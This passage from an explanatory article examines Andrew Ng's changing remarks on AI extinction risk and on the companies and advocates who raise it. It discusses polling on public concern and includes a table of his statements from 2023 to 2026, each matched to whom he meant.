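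A group that tests its messages can still be sincere. Charities and health campaigns do it too, and people who believed AI might kill everyone would want to know how to say so persuasively. Ng's complaint is stronger if a group switches from one danger to another depending on which gets the best response, and he said he considers whether a critic's position is consistent.

By autumn the argument about extinction had clearly returned. David Shor, a Democratic pollster whom Mowshowitz quoted, found that 64 per cent of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Another national poll found that nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. Members of Congress crowded into a meeting with Nate Soares to ask how much time they had.

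These results don't show that Ng was wrong in March, because the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation came later. They also measure something different from a message test. Voters can believe that AI might threaten humanity and still care more about rent, and Shor's figures suggest that many do. The subject's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. The question was also soft, since a voter who thinks it "somewhat likely" that AI "could" pose a threat hasn't said much about how probable extinction is. Mowshowitz welcomed the shift but doubted that all of it would remain after adjusting for how little most people had thought about the subject.

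But "beat it back" was too confident. A message that fails to move people at first may succeed after a frightening event, and in this case that took less than seven months. Neither its return nor even a permanent defeat in the polls would show whether the argument is right.

### Whom was he talking about?

Ng speaks quite differently about sincere believers, companies and the idea of extinction, so his harshest words make sense only when it is clear which of these he means.

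| When | What he said | Whom or what he meant |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | "High regard" | Some people who think AI could cause extinction |
| October 2023 | "Creating fear" | Large tech companies |
| October 2023 | "Colossally dumb" | Proposals to license AI |
| October 2023 | Doesn't doubt that many are sincere | People who worry about extinction |
| October 2024 | "Based less on science than science fiction" | Scenarios such as an AI takeover |
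| March 2026 | "I respect their intellectual honesty" | People sincerely concerned about a specific effect, such as extinction |
| March 2026 | "Propagandists" | Organisations that he thought put their own interests before the public's |
| September 2026 | "Wave of PR" | The tech industry |
| September 2026 | "Much more science fiction than science" | The concern about extinction |
| October 2026 | "Ridiculous statement for any business to make" | Companies that say they could wipe out humanity |

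His most respectful and most contemptuous remarks have different targets. In March 2026 he said he respected sincere people even when he deeply disagreed with them. According to NDTV Profit, he used the word "ridiculous" in October, at the summit in New Delhi, while explaining how companies impress investors. He was also judging the claim itself, since he added that technology doesn't work that way, but he did not call Hinton or Coxon ridiculous. When he used "science fiction" as an insult in September 2026, he was repeating nearly the same words he had used two years earlier.

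The Bloomberg interview fits this pattern least well. The two weeks that dismayed Ng began when Coxon, a researcher, gave up his job, and Ng described the result as a wave of PR. He may have meant only the companies, and the reports of the interview are short, so they may have left out something kind he said about sincere people. But a viewer who knew about the resignation could easily have thought he meant Coxon too.
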